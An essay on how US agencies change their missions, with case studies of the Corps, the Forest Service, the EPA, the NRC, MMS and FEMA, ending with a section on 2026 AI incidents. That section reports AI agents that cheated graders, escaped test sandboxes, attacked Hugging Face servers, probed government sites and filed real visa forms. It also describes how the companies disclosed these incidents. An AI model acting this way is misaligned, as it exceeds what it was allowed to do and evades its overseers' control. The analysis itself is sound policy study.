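The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, has built dams and canals to irrigate the American West since 1902. Engineers dominated it, as they did the Corps, and the Act applied to both agencies in the same way. Yet Mosher (1986) judged in *The Corps adapts, the Bureau founders* that the Corps had found a way to survive, while the Bureau might be becoming outdated.

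Mosher points to the agencies' supporters. The Corps worked in every state, while the Bureau served 17 western ones, where its main customers were farmers who wanted cheap water. The Corps also had more kinds of work to expand into. From 1972, for example, it issued permits for filling in wetlands, regulatory work that did not depend on building anything. This fits Carpenter's argument that agencies need diverse allies to take on new purposes. Because the Corps had better alternatives to its old work, comparing the two agencies' responses does not isolate the Act's effect.

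The Bureau did hire new kinds of staff, and they may have influenced some decisions. Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* describes the long dispute over Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded the Yavapai Indians' home. Older engineers were committed to the dam, and younger employees to a formal comparison of alternatives. The Bureau never built the dam, but the Yavapai also fought it, so its defeat doesn't show how much the younger staff could have achieved without outside opposition.

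In 1987 the Bureau of Reclamation announced that it would shift from construction to managing water and other resources. Daniel Beard, who became its commissioner in 1993, went further and held that the Bureau could supply more water to cities and natural areas without new dams and with little harm to farmers (High Country News, 1995). By then, rising costs, environmental opposition and a shortage of worthwhile sites had made new dams almost impossible, so the Bureau may have changed its mission mainly because it had little construction left to do.

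### The Forest Service

The Forest Service shows more clearly what a new profession can do and how long its members may have to wait for authority. In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Herbert Kaufman explained that the agency kept hundreds of scattered rangers working in much the same way by recruiting trained foresters, moving them often and promoting from within. Rangers in Montana and Georgia therefore learned the same idea of good forestry and could make similar decisions without asking Washington.

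The environmental duties of the 1970s weakened that uniformity. The Forest Service had to write impact statements, and a 1976 law required interdisciplinary teams to prepare a plan for each national forest. The agency hired many more wildlife biologists, hydrologists, archaeologists and other specialists. By about 1990 foresters had lost their near-monopoly on its professional jobs, though they still held most of the posts with authority over a forest.

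During that period, James Kennedy and colleagues surveyed Forest Service employees about what the agency rewarded and what it should reward. Employees said it rewarded loyalty and meeting targets, such as those for timber, but they thought it should put more weight on professional competence and healthy ecosystems. In other surveys from the period, Greg Brown and Charles Harris found that specialists from the newer professions tended to hold stronger environmental views than foresters and senior managers.

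These surveys cannot show how far the specialists had persuaded their colleagues, because younger foresters had grown up with the environmental movement and might have had different values from their elders anyway. But the results suggest that many employees had accepted a new purpose before the agency's reward system reflected it.

The Forest Service's use of its land changed later, and quite suddenly. Loggers cut more than 12 billion board feet of timber a year from the national forests in the late 1980s, but only about 4 billion in the mid-1990s. Environmental groups had sued to protect the northern spotted owl, which lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest, and in 1991 Judge William Dwyer stopped most timber sales in its habitat. He found that the government had deliberately refused to obey its own wildlife laws, and he blamed higher officials in the executive branch rather than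 the scientists and rangers. In 1993 Jack Ward Thomas became the first wildlife biologist to lead the Forest Service.

The specialists had been working there for years before logging fell, so hiring them was not enough to reduce it. But the lawsuits relied heavily on biologists' research, some of it by the government's own scientists, and Thomas had led an important study of the owl. Without that expertise, the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case, and the agency would have had fewer people able to write a lawful plan afterward.

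### Economists in the Antitrust Division

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, which sues companies that restrain competition, changed its idea of a good case with much less help from Congress. Its main statutes, from 1890 and 1914, are so broad that officials have to judge which business practices do enough harm to prosecute. For decades lawyers made that judgment, and economists mostly gathered figures for cases the lawyers had already chosen.

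In *Antitrust and the Triumph of Economics* (1991), the political scientist Marc Allen Eisner traced how the economists gained influence. Donald Turner, a lawyer with a doctorate in economics, took over the division in 1965 and brought in academic economists as advisers. In the early 1970s the division created an economics office and hired more people with doctorates. They began to evaluate cases before the division filed them, so they could argue that a case was not worth bringing.

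This mattered because lawyers who found evidence of a violation tended to ask whether the government would win, while economists tended to ask whether the practice raised prices or reduced output. The economists sometimes concluded that it did neither. The division gradually brought fewer cases against mergers of companies in unrelated markets and against restrictions that manufacturers placed on their dealers, and focused more on price fixing among competitors.

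Eisner argues that this change was well under way before President Reagan took office in 1981, because the economists were already part of the division's routine. Many people associate the change with Reagan, whose appointees were skeptical of traditional antitrust policy. Judged by the markers of redefinition, the division had changed whom it hired and what it counted as a case, but its written purpose had stayed almost the same.

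Other explanations are possible. Congress made price-fixing a felony in 1974, which gave prosecutors a reason to pursue it. In 1977 the Supreme Court made it harder to win cases about some restrictions on dealers. Judges and law professors were reading the same economic research as the division's staff. Even without its own economists, the division might have dropped many of the old cases because it expected to lose them.

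Critics think the newer approach, shaped by the economists, made the division too tolerant of large companies, because estimates of prices don't measure those companies' political power. When an agency hires members of a profession to solve a new problem, it is also choosing how to define that problem, since the profession can help it notice one kind of harm while leading it to discount another.

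### What keeps a mandate from becoming paperwork

The evidence is strongest for outside enforcement. Andrews concluded that no agency had made a substantial effort to carry out the Act without effective pressure from outside. According to the Environmental Law Institute, Justice Thurgood Marshall in the 1970s credited the Act's success to the body of law that judges had built around its vague wording. The Act left agencies free to write most of their own instructions, and an agency that nobody was likely to sue could leave that work undone. *NEPA in Practice*, an article from the Act's first decade, cites a survey in which only 30 of 65 agencies had listed the kinds of action that might affect the environment.

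Lawsuits are better at changing an agency's projects than its mission. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking* notes that opponents had challenged many individual highways, but nobody had meaningfully evaluated the highway program as a whole. A plaintiff needs a particular decision to challenge, and a judge who finds an environmental impact statement inadequate usually orders a better one, which the agency can produce by hiring consultants to write a longer document.

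Staff with their own professional standards make this less likely. A biologist who signs a misleading statement risks losing the respect of other biologists, including those who may later testify against the agency. Teodoro made a similar argument about agency heads hired from outside. The Corps' economist and the Forest Service's biologists had learned their standards outside their agencies.

Such specialists still need a say in decisions. The antitrust economists had one because they evaluated cases before the division filed them. The FBI's analysts lacked one in their first years, as did the Forest Service's biologists when officials above them set timber targets. *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act processes across federal land management agencies* (Stern and Mortimer, 2009) found that the Corps, the Forest Service and two other agencies gave officials at every level broad discretion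 over how to comply. A specialist's influence can therefore depend on who runs the local office.

Scholars and officials still disagree about how much the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) achieved. The Council on Environmental Quality (1997), which oversees the Act, reviewed its first 25 years and called it a success because it had made agencies take a hard look at the consequences of their actions. But an agency can examine the consequences of a dam and still decide to build it. Randolph and Ortolano, in *Effect of NEPA on the Corps of Engineers' New Melones Project*, thought agencies were writing more and better environmental impact statements but questioned whether this was changing their decisions.

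In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies about what an impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act should cover. The ruling may help settle the argument over why agencies' environmental specialists have influence. If their influence comes mainly from the threat of lawsuits, managers should now begin to overrule them more often. If they keep most of it, that will be good evidence that some agencies have adopted the Act's purpose as their own.

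## Before-and-after studies of reorganization

The Army Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and the Antitrust Division all took on new work inside organizations that already existed. After a serious failure, politicians often want a more drastic change, such as splitting an agency, merging it into another or building a new one from parts of several others. Because the same work continues under a different structure, researchers can study whether creating a new agency works better than reforming an old one.

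### Why a reorganized agency usually looks better

Reorganizations tend to follow failures, so some improvement would be likely even if the new structure made no difference. An agency that handles one hurricane very badly probably had bad luck as well as bad management, and will probably handle the next one better. Budgets also tend to rise after a failure, and officials are more careful while the public is watching.

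When a disaster is rare, its absence after a reform is weak evidence that the reform worked. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a spill far larger than any from federal offshore drilling since at least 1975. Suppose the yearly chance of such a spill is 1 in 36, based on one spill in the 36 years from 1975 through 2010. With no reform, the chance of avoiding another for 15 years is (35/36)¹⁵, or about 66 percent. A reform that halved the yearly risk would raise that chance only to about 81 percent.

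The five markers of redefinition are more helpful here, because most of them are visible without waiting for another disaster.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

After World War II, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and ensuring its safety. Legislators came to see this as an inherent conflict of interest and abolished the AEC in 1974 (Fernandez and Graham, *Reform of Public Organisations*, 2010). The promotional work went to what is now the Department of Energy, and the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

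The NRC opened in January 1975 with the AEC's regulatory staff, rules and licenses. Its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The AEC had already separated its regulators somewhat from the rest of the agency, giving them their own director in 1961 and their own offices in 1963. The law that created the NRC mainly changed the job of the commissioners, who no longer had to promote reactors as well as regulate them.

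The NRC's early decisions resembled the AEC's last ones. In September 1974 the AEC ordered 21 reactors to shut down so that inspectors could look for cracks in cooling pipes. Its successor, the NRC, gave a similar order to 23 reactors in January 1975. Without the AEC's order for comparison, the NRC's would look like a bold start for a new safety agency.

The NRC was slower to change what it counted as a case. Its staff worked mostly on reviewing designs for new plants, and much less on learning from plants already in operation. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. In March 1979 a similar sequence led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

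John Kemeny's presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. It also criticized a preoccupation with equipment at the expense of the people operating it. The NRC then created an office to analyze operating experience and stationed inspectors at every plant. The existing agency made these changes after the accident, four years after it was split from the AEC.

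The split may still have helped. Commissioners who were also promoting nuclear power might have resisted the lessons of Three Mile Island, though no one can know what an undivided AEC would have done. But a new name and a single written purpose were not enough to change the staff's habits.

### The Minerals Management Service as a new agency

Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased federal waters to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The Interior Department broke it up a month after the explosion. Carrigan points out in *Reform in Real Time* that MMS had itself been created by a reorganization meant to fix an earlier failure.

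Until 1982 the US Geological Survey collected the royalties that companies owe for oil and gas from public land, with each of its 11 regional offices working independently. A commission found that this was costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the task had never gained much support in a scientific agency. One would expect this of a duty far from the staff's core task.

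Interior Secretary James Watt responded by creating MMS. The royalty staff worked in Colorado and came overwhelmingly from tax and business backgrounds, while the engineers, scientists and inspectors in charge of offshore drilling worked mainly in Louisiana. The royalty program therefore had a new organization, staff from a suitable profession and a clear task.

It still disappointed Congress, and by 1985 legislators were holding hearings on missing and incorrect payments to Native American landowners. From 1986 through 2009, GAO issued 34 reports on revenue collection, only seven on offshore management, and eight on both. These counts reflect legislators' interest as well as the agency's performance, but the reports identified a specific problem. The separation that had let the accountants build their own expertise also made it harder for them to get the production data they needed from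 the people who oversaw the wells.

### Did combined missions cause the spill?

Many people blamed the spill on MMS's combination of missions, reasoning that an agency that earned money from drilling would be reluctant to restrict it. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the missions conflicted and had to be divided. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) notes that this response implied that separating the functions would have made the accident less likely.

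Carrigan disagrees, for several reasons:

- Revenue collection was already separate. The tax staff and the drilling regulators worked in different states, had different training and struggled even to share data.
- The agency's worst scandal was in the revenue division. In 2008 investigators reported that employees there had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. These were not the people who inspected rigs.
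- Politicians wanted more drilling. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases, and later laws continued to encourage exploration or raise more revenue.
- Congress had stopped asking about safety. From 1982 through 1995, 22 hearings with MMS witnesses included a substantial discussion of regulation. From 1996 through 2009 there was one, and it was mostly about drilling on land.
- The public had changed too. In 1990 Gallup's respondents favored protecting the environment over economic growth by almost four to one. By early 2010, those who put growth first had a 15-point lead.

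On this account, the regulators were lenient because almost everyone they answered to wanted oil, and because past experience suggested that offshore drilling was safe. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same Congress and public, and had the same reasons to think drilling was safe.

The argument is convincing about revenue collection but less so about leasing. The program that sold drilling rights also inspected the rigs, and its functions overlapped considerably. The national commission that investigated the spill thought MMS had a built-in incentive from the beginning to promote drilling. Political pressure and a conflict of missions could also reinforce each other. The head of a separate safety agency might have warned Congress that companies were moving into deep water faster than inspectors could learn to oversee them, but the head of MMS also had successful lease sales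 to report.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, compared a broad set of federal agencies using performance ratings from the White House budget office, and found that regulators that also had other kinds of duties did worse on average. But some of those duties depend on the same information, so dividing them between agencies can be worse than keeping them together. The average result therefore leaves open whether splitting these agencies would help.

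### Breaking up the agency and putting it back together

In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the Minerals Management Service (MMS) split into three bodies, one to collect revenue, one to handle leasing, and one, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, to regulate drilling. The revenue division had always been separate, so it moved easily and almost intact within five months. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011.

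Even then, daily work changed little. The two offshore bureaus kept the same New Orleans office and computer system. Planners had identified 49 points at which the bureaus depended on each other and arranged for them to keep sharing information. One senior official told GAO that staff would still be able to "walk down the hall" to settle questions with colleagues.

Congress approved $29 million in emergency funds for the regulators, and the Obama administration asked for another $91 million. New rules required stronger well designs and more testing of blowout preventers, the devices that seal a well in an emergency. Another rule required each company to have a system for finding and managing its own hazards. This meaningfully changed what regulators examined, because they could now fail a company for how it managed risk even if its equipment passed inspection.

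The dates make it hard to credit these changes to the split. The department halted deepwater drilling in May 2010, demanded new safety checks in June and issued both major rules in October, a year before it separated leasing from safety. MMS had begun drafting the hazard management rule in 2006, and pressure from the spill led officials to finish it.

Attention faded quickly. Carrigan counted about 20 articles on offshore oil and gas in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* in March 2010, more than 200 in May, and close to the normal number by August. Congress held 14 hearings with officials from MMS or its successors in 2010 but only five in 2012. By March 2011, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those who did the reverse by 18 points, a slightly wider margin than before the spill. In January 2012 President Obama announced that he was opening more than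 75 percent of the country's potential offshore oil and gas resources.

Carrigan calls the breakup largely symbolic and sees some value in that, because a crisis can push politicians into reforms that the public soon stops wanting, and a gesture that is easy to reverse does less damage. But people rarely think about blowouts in ordinary years, so their return to other concerns may show that they had stopped paying attention to the risk rather than that they had considered and accepted it.

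In July 2026 the Interior Department reversed the split by merging the two offshore bureaus. Democrats and environmentalists complained that this undid key reforms from 2010 (Stevenson (2026), *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Lawmakers had already asked for an investigation, arguing that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson (2026), *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). If Carrigan is right about how little the split changed, the merger should do little direct harm. It would be more worrying if the safety staff also lost their separate budget or their access to senior officials.

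### Assembling the Environmental Protection Agency

When President Nixon proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in July 1970, he described the environment as a single, interrelated system and said too many departments shared responsibility for it. The agency opened that December and took over air pollution and solid waste programs from the health department, water pollution programs from the Interior Department, pesticide registration from the Agriculture Department, and some radiation work from the Atomic Energy Commission.

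Most of the first employees came with those programs. The first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, came from the Justice Department and had prosecuted polluters in Indiana. Within days of the EPA's opening, he gave Atlanta, Cleveland and Detroit six months to stop violating water standards or face legal action. These deadlines gave staff from very different offices a common way to judge success. The workforce grew from about 5,700 in fiscal year 1971 to 8,400 a year later.

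Pesticide regulation is the best test of a changed mission because the same office did the work before and after the move. The Department of Agriculture had registered pesticides mainly as a service to farmers. In early 1971 Ruckelshaus declined to suspend the insecticide DDT immediately, partly on the advice of staff who had come from that department. In June 1972 he banned nearly all remaining uses of DDT, overruling a hearing examiner who had found that those uses should continue. An agriculture secretary would probably not have made that decision.

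The new agency was only part of the reason. Environmental groups had gone to court over DDT, and in January 1971 a federal appeals court ordered the EPA to start proceedings to cancel the pesticide's registrations. The Agriculture Department had also started to restrict DDT before it lost the program. Even so, moving the final decision away from an official who answered to farmers probably mattered a great deal.

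The EPA was less successful at treating the environment as one system. Each program it inherited came with its own statute, and Congress soon passed stronger, separate laws on air, water, drinking water and waste. Planners had hoped to dissolve the old programs and group people by function, such as research or enforcement. Ruckelshaus created some functional offices but kept separate programs for air, water and pesticides, each with its own legal deadlines and congressional overseers. A power plant could therefore remove sulfur from its smoke to satisfy one office and produce sludge that another office had to deal with.

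The EPA changed faster than the NRC, but it also had more public and legal support. It opened just over seven months after the first Earth Day, when millions of people demonstrated for environmental protection, and four weeks before Nixon signed a much stronger Clean Air Act. The same public pressure was also changing the Army Corps of Engineers, an existing agency. The EPA's early record is therefore good evidence that these conditions together can change an agency, but it does not isolate the effect of being new.

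### FEMA before and under Witt

FEMA allows a different comparison because largely the same organization operated under several administrative arrangements. Before 1979, the housing department handled disaster relief. FEMA then became an independent agency, later gained cabinet rank, and in March 2003 joined the Department of Homeland Security, according to GAO.

FEMA's first attempt to redefine its mission failed. Louis Giuffrida, whom President Reagan chose to run the agency in 1981, wanted it to play a leading part in national security. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) quotes a colleague who said Giuffrida imagined a "junior CIA or FBI". Giuffrida's staff wrote contingency plans that included martial law, and the attorney general objected to FEMA becoming an "emergency czar". FEMA had neither the expertise nor the influence for the role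 Giuffrida wanted. He resigned in 1985 after a federal investigation into alleged fraud and mismanagement.

In the early 1990s, the security work still accounted for about 38 percent of FEMA's staff and 27 percent of its budget, not counting the disaster relief fund. *Using Organizations* recounts that when Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, FEMA did not make its advanced communications system available, so staff bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. Congress told the agency to improve or face abolition, according to the Hoover Institution.

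James Lee Witt became director in 1993 and reformed FEMA from within. His changes appear on all five markers:

- Written purpose: he put "all hazards" at the center of FEMA's mission, giving priority to skills that are useful in any disaster, such as evacuation and damage assessment.
- Money and staff: he closed the national security directorate, reassigned more than 100 of its people and, with Congress's agreement, moved nearly $200 million to general disaster programs.
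- Hiring and promotion: he eliminated ten posts for presidential appointees and gave senior jobs to respected emergency managers.
- What counts as a success: staff began to judge themselves by how quickly help arrived and how disaster victims felt about it.
- Decisions: in August 1993 FEMA sent twelve truckloads of supplies to North Carolina before a hurricane reached land, instead of waiting for the state to ask.

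The new purpose predated Witt. State and local emergency managers had been developing the all-hazards approach for years, and FEMA had adopted it in a 1992 response plan. Congress had commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration that recommended most of the reorganization. Witt read it and carried out much of it under his existing authority, without waiting for a new law. Unlike Giuffrida, he had the agreement of emergency managers and a task that FEMA could do. He also lobbied constantly, meeting the chairs of twenty congressional committees in his first months.

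The changes took longer to reach some places. Government Executive's *Mastering Disaster* (1999) reports an interview with a Madison County official who had found FEMA's decisions arbitrary after one disaster but thought it a changed agency a year later, after Hurricane Fran. Fran struck in 1996, so the bad experience came about two years into Witt's term. The official also said the county's expectations had become more realistic by the time of Fran.

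There are other reasons to discount FEMA's recovery. Roberts notes that no catastrophic disaster occurred during Witt's eight years. The government also declared more disasters and spent more on them, which was bound to please the recipients. He cites Garrett and Sobel (2003), who found that politically important states received more disaster declarations. William Cumming, a former FEMA lawyer, thought the security programs had been an easy scapegoat for an agency that had too few people and too little money.

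Under the new mission, Witt moved resources toward common disasters, which was sensible but left FEMA less ready for terrorism, a growing threat. In the late 1990s, a national commission considered FEMA to lead preparations for terrorism but found that the agency no longer had the culture or capabilities.

### FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security

In 2004, more than a year after the merger, Roberts thought that FEMA's good reputation was protecting it. He reported that its leaders had resisted pressure to put terrorism first, and that the agency remained much the same while others in the department changed.

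That judgment looked too hopeful after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans a year later. Ansell and colleagues, who draw partly on Roberts's later work, describe FEMA as an agency in decline. The department had moved preparedness programs to another office, and disputes over jurisdiction separated the people who planned for disasters from those who responded. Experienced employees were leaving. FEMA ranked last in a 2003 survey of job satisfaction at government agencies and 29th out of 30 in 2005.

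The merger was only one cause. In 2001, two years before FEMA joined the department, President Bush appointed a political ally with little disaster experience to run it. Katrina was also far worse than anything Witt had faced, and Ansell and colleagues acknowledge that it might have overwhelmed any agency. But the merger plausibly made recovery harder, because FEMA's director no longer controlled preparedness and had to compete for attention in a department created to stop terrorists.

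After Katrina, officials debated whether to abolish FEMA, make it independent again or keep it where it was. In 2006 Congress kept it in the Department of Homeland Security but in effect wrote part of Witt's approach into law. The law returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA and limited the secretary's power to take functions away. It also required future administrators to have experience in emergency management and let them advise the president directly.

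The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) testified that the act had strengthened FEMA's position and improved its ability to prepare and respond. The inspector general, Richard Skinner, also concluded that leadership mattered more than structure and that removing FEMA from the department would cause considerable upheaval (Government Executive's *Moving FEMA out of Homeland Security could pose risks*, 2009). Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, who had helped to write the act, said it had built a "new, stronger FEMA" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *SUPPORT FOR KEEPING FEMA IN DHS GROWS*).

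FEMA had not faced another disaster like Katrina by 2009. Its later record under the same law was mixed. Its response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 won wide praise, but it ran short of staff and supplies when Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017. This supports Skinner's view that structure is not decisive, although Puerto Rico was also much harder to reach.

The statute could not guarantee experienced leadership either. FEMA had no permanent administrator for nearly the first nineteen months of President Trump's second term, until Cameron Hamilton took the post in August 2026 (Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). Acting officials ran the agency until then, which let the administration avoid the Senate's check on their qualifications. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, describes an agency rebuilding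 after a year of upheaval. FEMA may be reorganized again. In 2025 a House committee approved a major overhaul that would make it independent again, but as of July 2026 the bill had not reached a floor vote (Davidson (2026), in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*).

### Comparing new agencies with internal reform

The table compares what changed in the first years after four of these reorganizations. Only FEMA under Witt was an internal reform.

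| Marker | NRC, 1975–1979 | Offshore bureaus, 2010–2012 | EPA, 1970–1972 | FEMA, 1993–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Safety without promotion | Leasing, safety and revenue separated | Pollution control under several laws | All hazards |
| Money and staff | The AEC's regulatory staff | More money, mostly the same people | Inherited staff, then rapid growth | Moved from national security |
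| Hiring and promotion | AEC veterans in senior posts | An outsider led the breakup | A prosecutor at the top | Emergency managers in senior posts |
| Cases and success | Mainly design reviews | Company safety systems added | Enforcement against polluters | Speed of help |
| Decisions | Similar to the AEC's | Drilling halt, then wide leasing | Most uses of DDT banned | Supplies sent before a request |

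Neither route was consistently faster. Witt changed FEMA's decisions within months, and the EPA threatened cities with legal action in its first weeks. The NRC opened promptly but did not change how it learned from operating plants until four years later, after an accident. Creating an agency can be quick, particularly when a president or secretary does it by order, but that speed has little to do with how soon its staff start to work differently.

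Inherited staff explain much of this. A "new" agency in these cases was usually a group of experienced officials with a new name and a new superior, so it already had a core task to protect. The royalty division at MMS came closest to a fresh start, and it lost touch with the people whose data it needed. At the EPA, inherited pesticide specialists gave much the same advice as before, but Ruckelshaus did not have to keep accepting it. Where new agencies made different decisions, the change of superior seems to have mattered more than any quick change in the staff.

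Opponents had less influence over the original designs than one would expect from Moe's account of agencies built by compromise. Nixon created the EPA under a reorganization power that let Congress reject his plan but not rewrite it, and Salazar needed no legislation. Opposition came later, when Anne Gorsuch, whom President Reagan chose to lead the EPA in 1981, cut its budget by more than a fifth before she resigned in 1983. The political scientist B. Dan Wood studied the agency's clean air enforcement in those years and found that it sometimes moved in the opposite direction from what the administration wanted. By then many employees evidently regarded enforcement as their own mission, and strong statutes gave them a legal basis for it.

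Witt's reforms had no such protection, so the Bush administration was able to end Project Impact. A new agency is not automatically safer. Interior could undo the offshore split by its own decision, and Lewis found that most new agencies eventually end. The comparison suggests that durability depends less on whether an agency is new than on whether statutes and committed staff support what it does.

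The risk of losing expertise is greater when a reorganization separates people who rely on each other's work. When Congress divided the AEC, the national laboratories went to the side that promoted nuclear power, so the NRC had to arrange research through another agency's facilities. FEMA's planners and responders lost contact after 2003. The offshore bureaus avoided this damage only by keeping nearly all their old connections. An internal reform can also discard expertise, as Witt's did on terrorism, but its leader can at least see what the agency is giving up.

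A new agency may also receive a clear purpose without the power to act on it. The European Union set up the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, after mad cow disease and other food scares. Fernandez and Graham note that its mandate covers identifying emerging risks as well as assessing known ones. But it can only advise, because the European Commission and the member states kept the authority to regulate. The agency can therefore meet the first four markers of a distinct mission and still depend on older institutions for the fifth.

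Britain tried another approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Its energy department had both promoted North Sea production and regulated its safety. In 1991 the government moved the safety work to the Health and Safety Executive, which had inspected factories and other workplaces since 1975 and whose staff already judged themselves by whether they prevented accidents. New rules soon required each operator to present a reasoned case that its platform was safe. The disaster, the transfer and the new rules came too close together to separate their effects. But the transfer avoided a difficulty common to the American cases, because officials did not have to invent a safety mission or persuade production specialists to adopt one. This option is available only if an existing agency already has a core task that suits the new problem.

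## AI incidents in 2026 as focusing events for misalignment

Deepwater Horizon, Piper Alpha and Hurricane Katrina killed people, and the damage was visible on television. The leading AI incidents of 2026 were much less destructive, and the public knew about most of them only because companies disclosed them. But in several, AI systems did things nobody had told them to do, so it is reasonable to look among these incidents for a focusing event about misalignment.

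### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models made by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using computers it thought had no internet access and leaving out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. An internal research model did most of the damage. Many copies of it were working separately as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They found a way onto the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and attacked Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

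The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating, but wrongly expected the grading program to reject those answers. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Some other agents refused to take part.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behavior. The models cheated to earn rewards, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. This kind of cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The behavior fits the definition of misalignment because OpenAI had asked the models to solve hacking problems, not to attack another company.

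### An escape during training

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the pause ended on October 1. Later that month, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

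The news of the pause came just after another disclosure. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet. At the Department of Education, they found developers' access keys but gathered only public information.

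### Visa applications and a false tip

In October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). By early December the company had revised how it evaluates models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

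This incident is less clearly misalignment. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents filed the applications after their practice environments failed to load. If the agents treated the real website as part of the exercise, Shah and colleagues would probably call it a mistake. It would look more like misalignment if the agents had recognized that the site was real and continued anyway.

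### A researcher resigns

The remaining case was a warning about future harm. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

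### How well the cases fit the definition

The table scores each case on the four parts of the definition of a focusing event.

| Case | Sudden | Rare | Harmful | Learned of together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Mostly; it took days, but signs appeared in May | Yes, at the time | Yes, to one company | Apparently |
| September escape and pause | Yes | No; it resembled July | Barely | Apparently, but days later |
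| Visa applications and false tip | No; they began in May | Unusual in kind | Slightly | Yes, within about a day |
| Coxon's resignation | Yes | Partly; other researchers had quit with warnings | No | Yes |

Only the Hugging Face attack comes close to meeting all four criteria. It had a named victim, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". But the harm was modest compared with that of an oil spill. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and most people would not have noticed the attack without an announcement.

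It also soon stopped looking rare. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million records of model activity (Anthropic). The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, disclosed in August that models had taken unsanctioned actions during its tests (KRDO). Some of this increase is probably due to better searching. The Dutch prison system had an institutional crisis while its escape rate was falling, and AI companies could likewise face a crisis while their incident rate falls if they look harder for incidents and publish what they find.

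A stream of small disclosures may also affect politics differently from one large shock. Each one reminds people of the problem, but officials can get used to the disclosures, and none creates a deadline. Kingdon distinguished focusing events from indicators, such as accident rates, which draw attention more gradually. By October, AI incidents had begun to resemble an indicator, although nobody knew how many had gone undetected.

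The last criterion, that everyone learns of the event together, is harder for AI incidents to meet. After a hurricane, reporters and officials can inspect the damage for themselves. In these AI incidents, the company usually held the evidence, chose when to release it and wrote the first description. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an AI agent, but the public did not know whose agent it was until OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose another case, in which agents took over a page on a German wiki to exchange messages, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

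### A hack, a leak, negligence or an unintended aim

OpenAI's own description of the attack changed in about five weeks. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) first called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and filed the announcement under "Security". The statement mentioned a need to strengthen alignment but mostly discussed what the models could do and how defenders should prepare. By August 26, the company was calling the models' actions "misaligned" and the incident a "warning shot", because the agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed".

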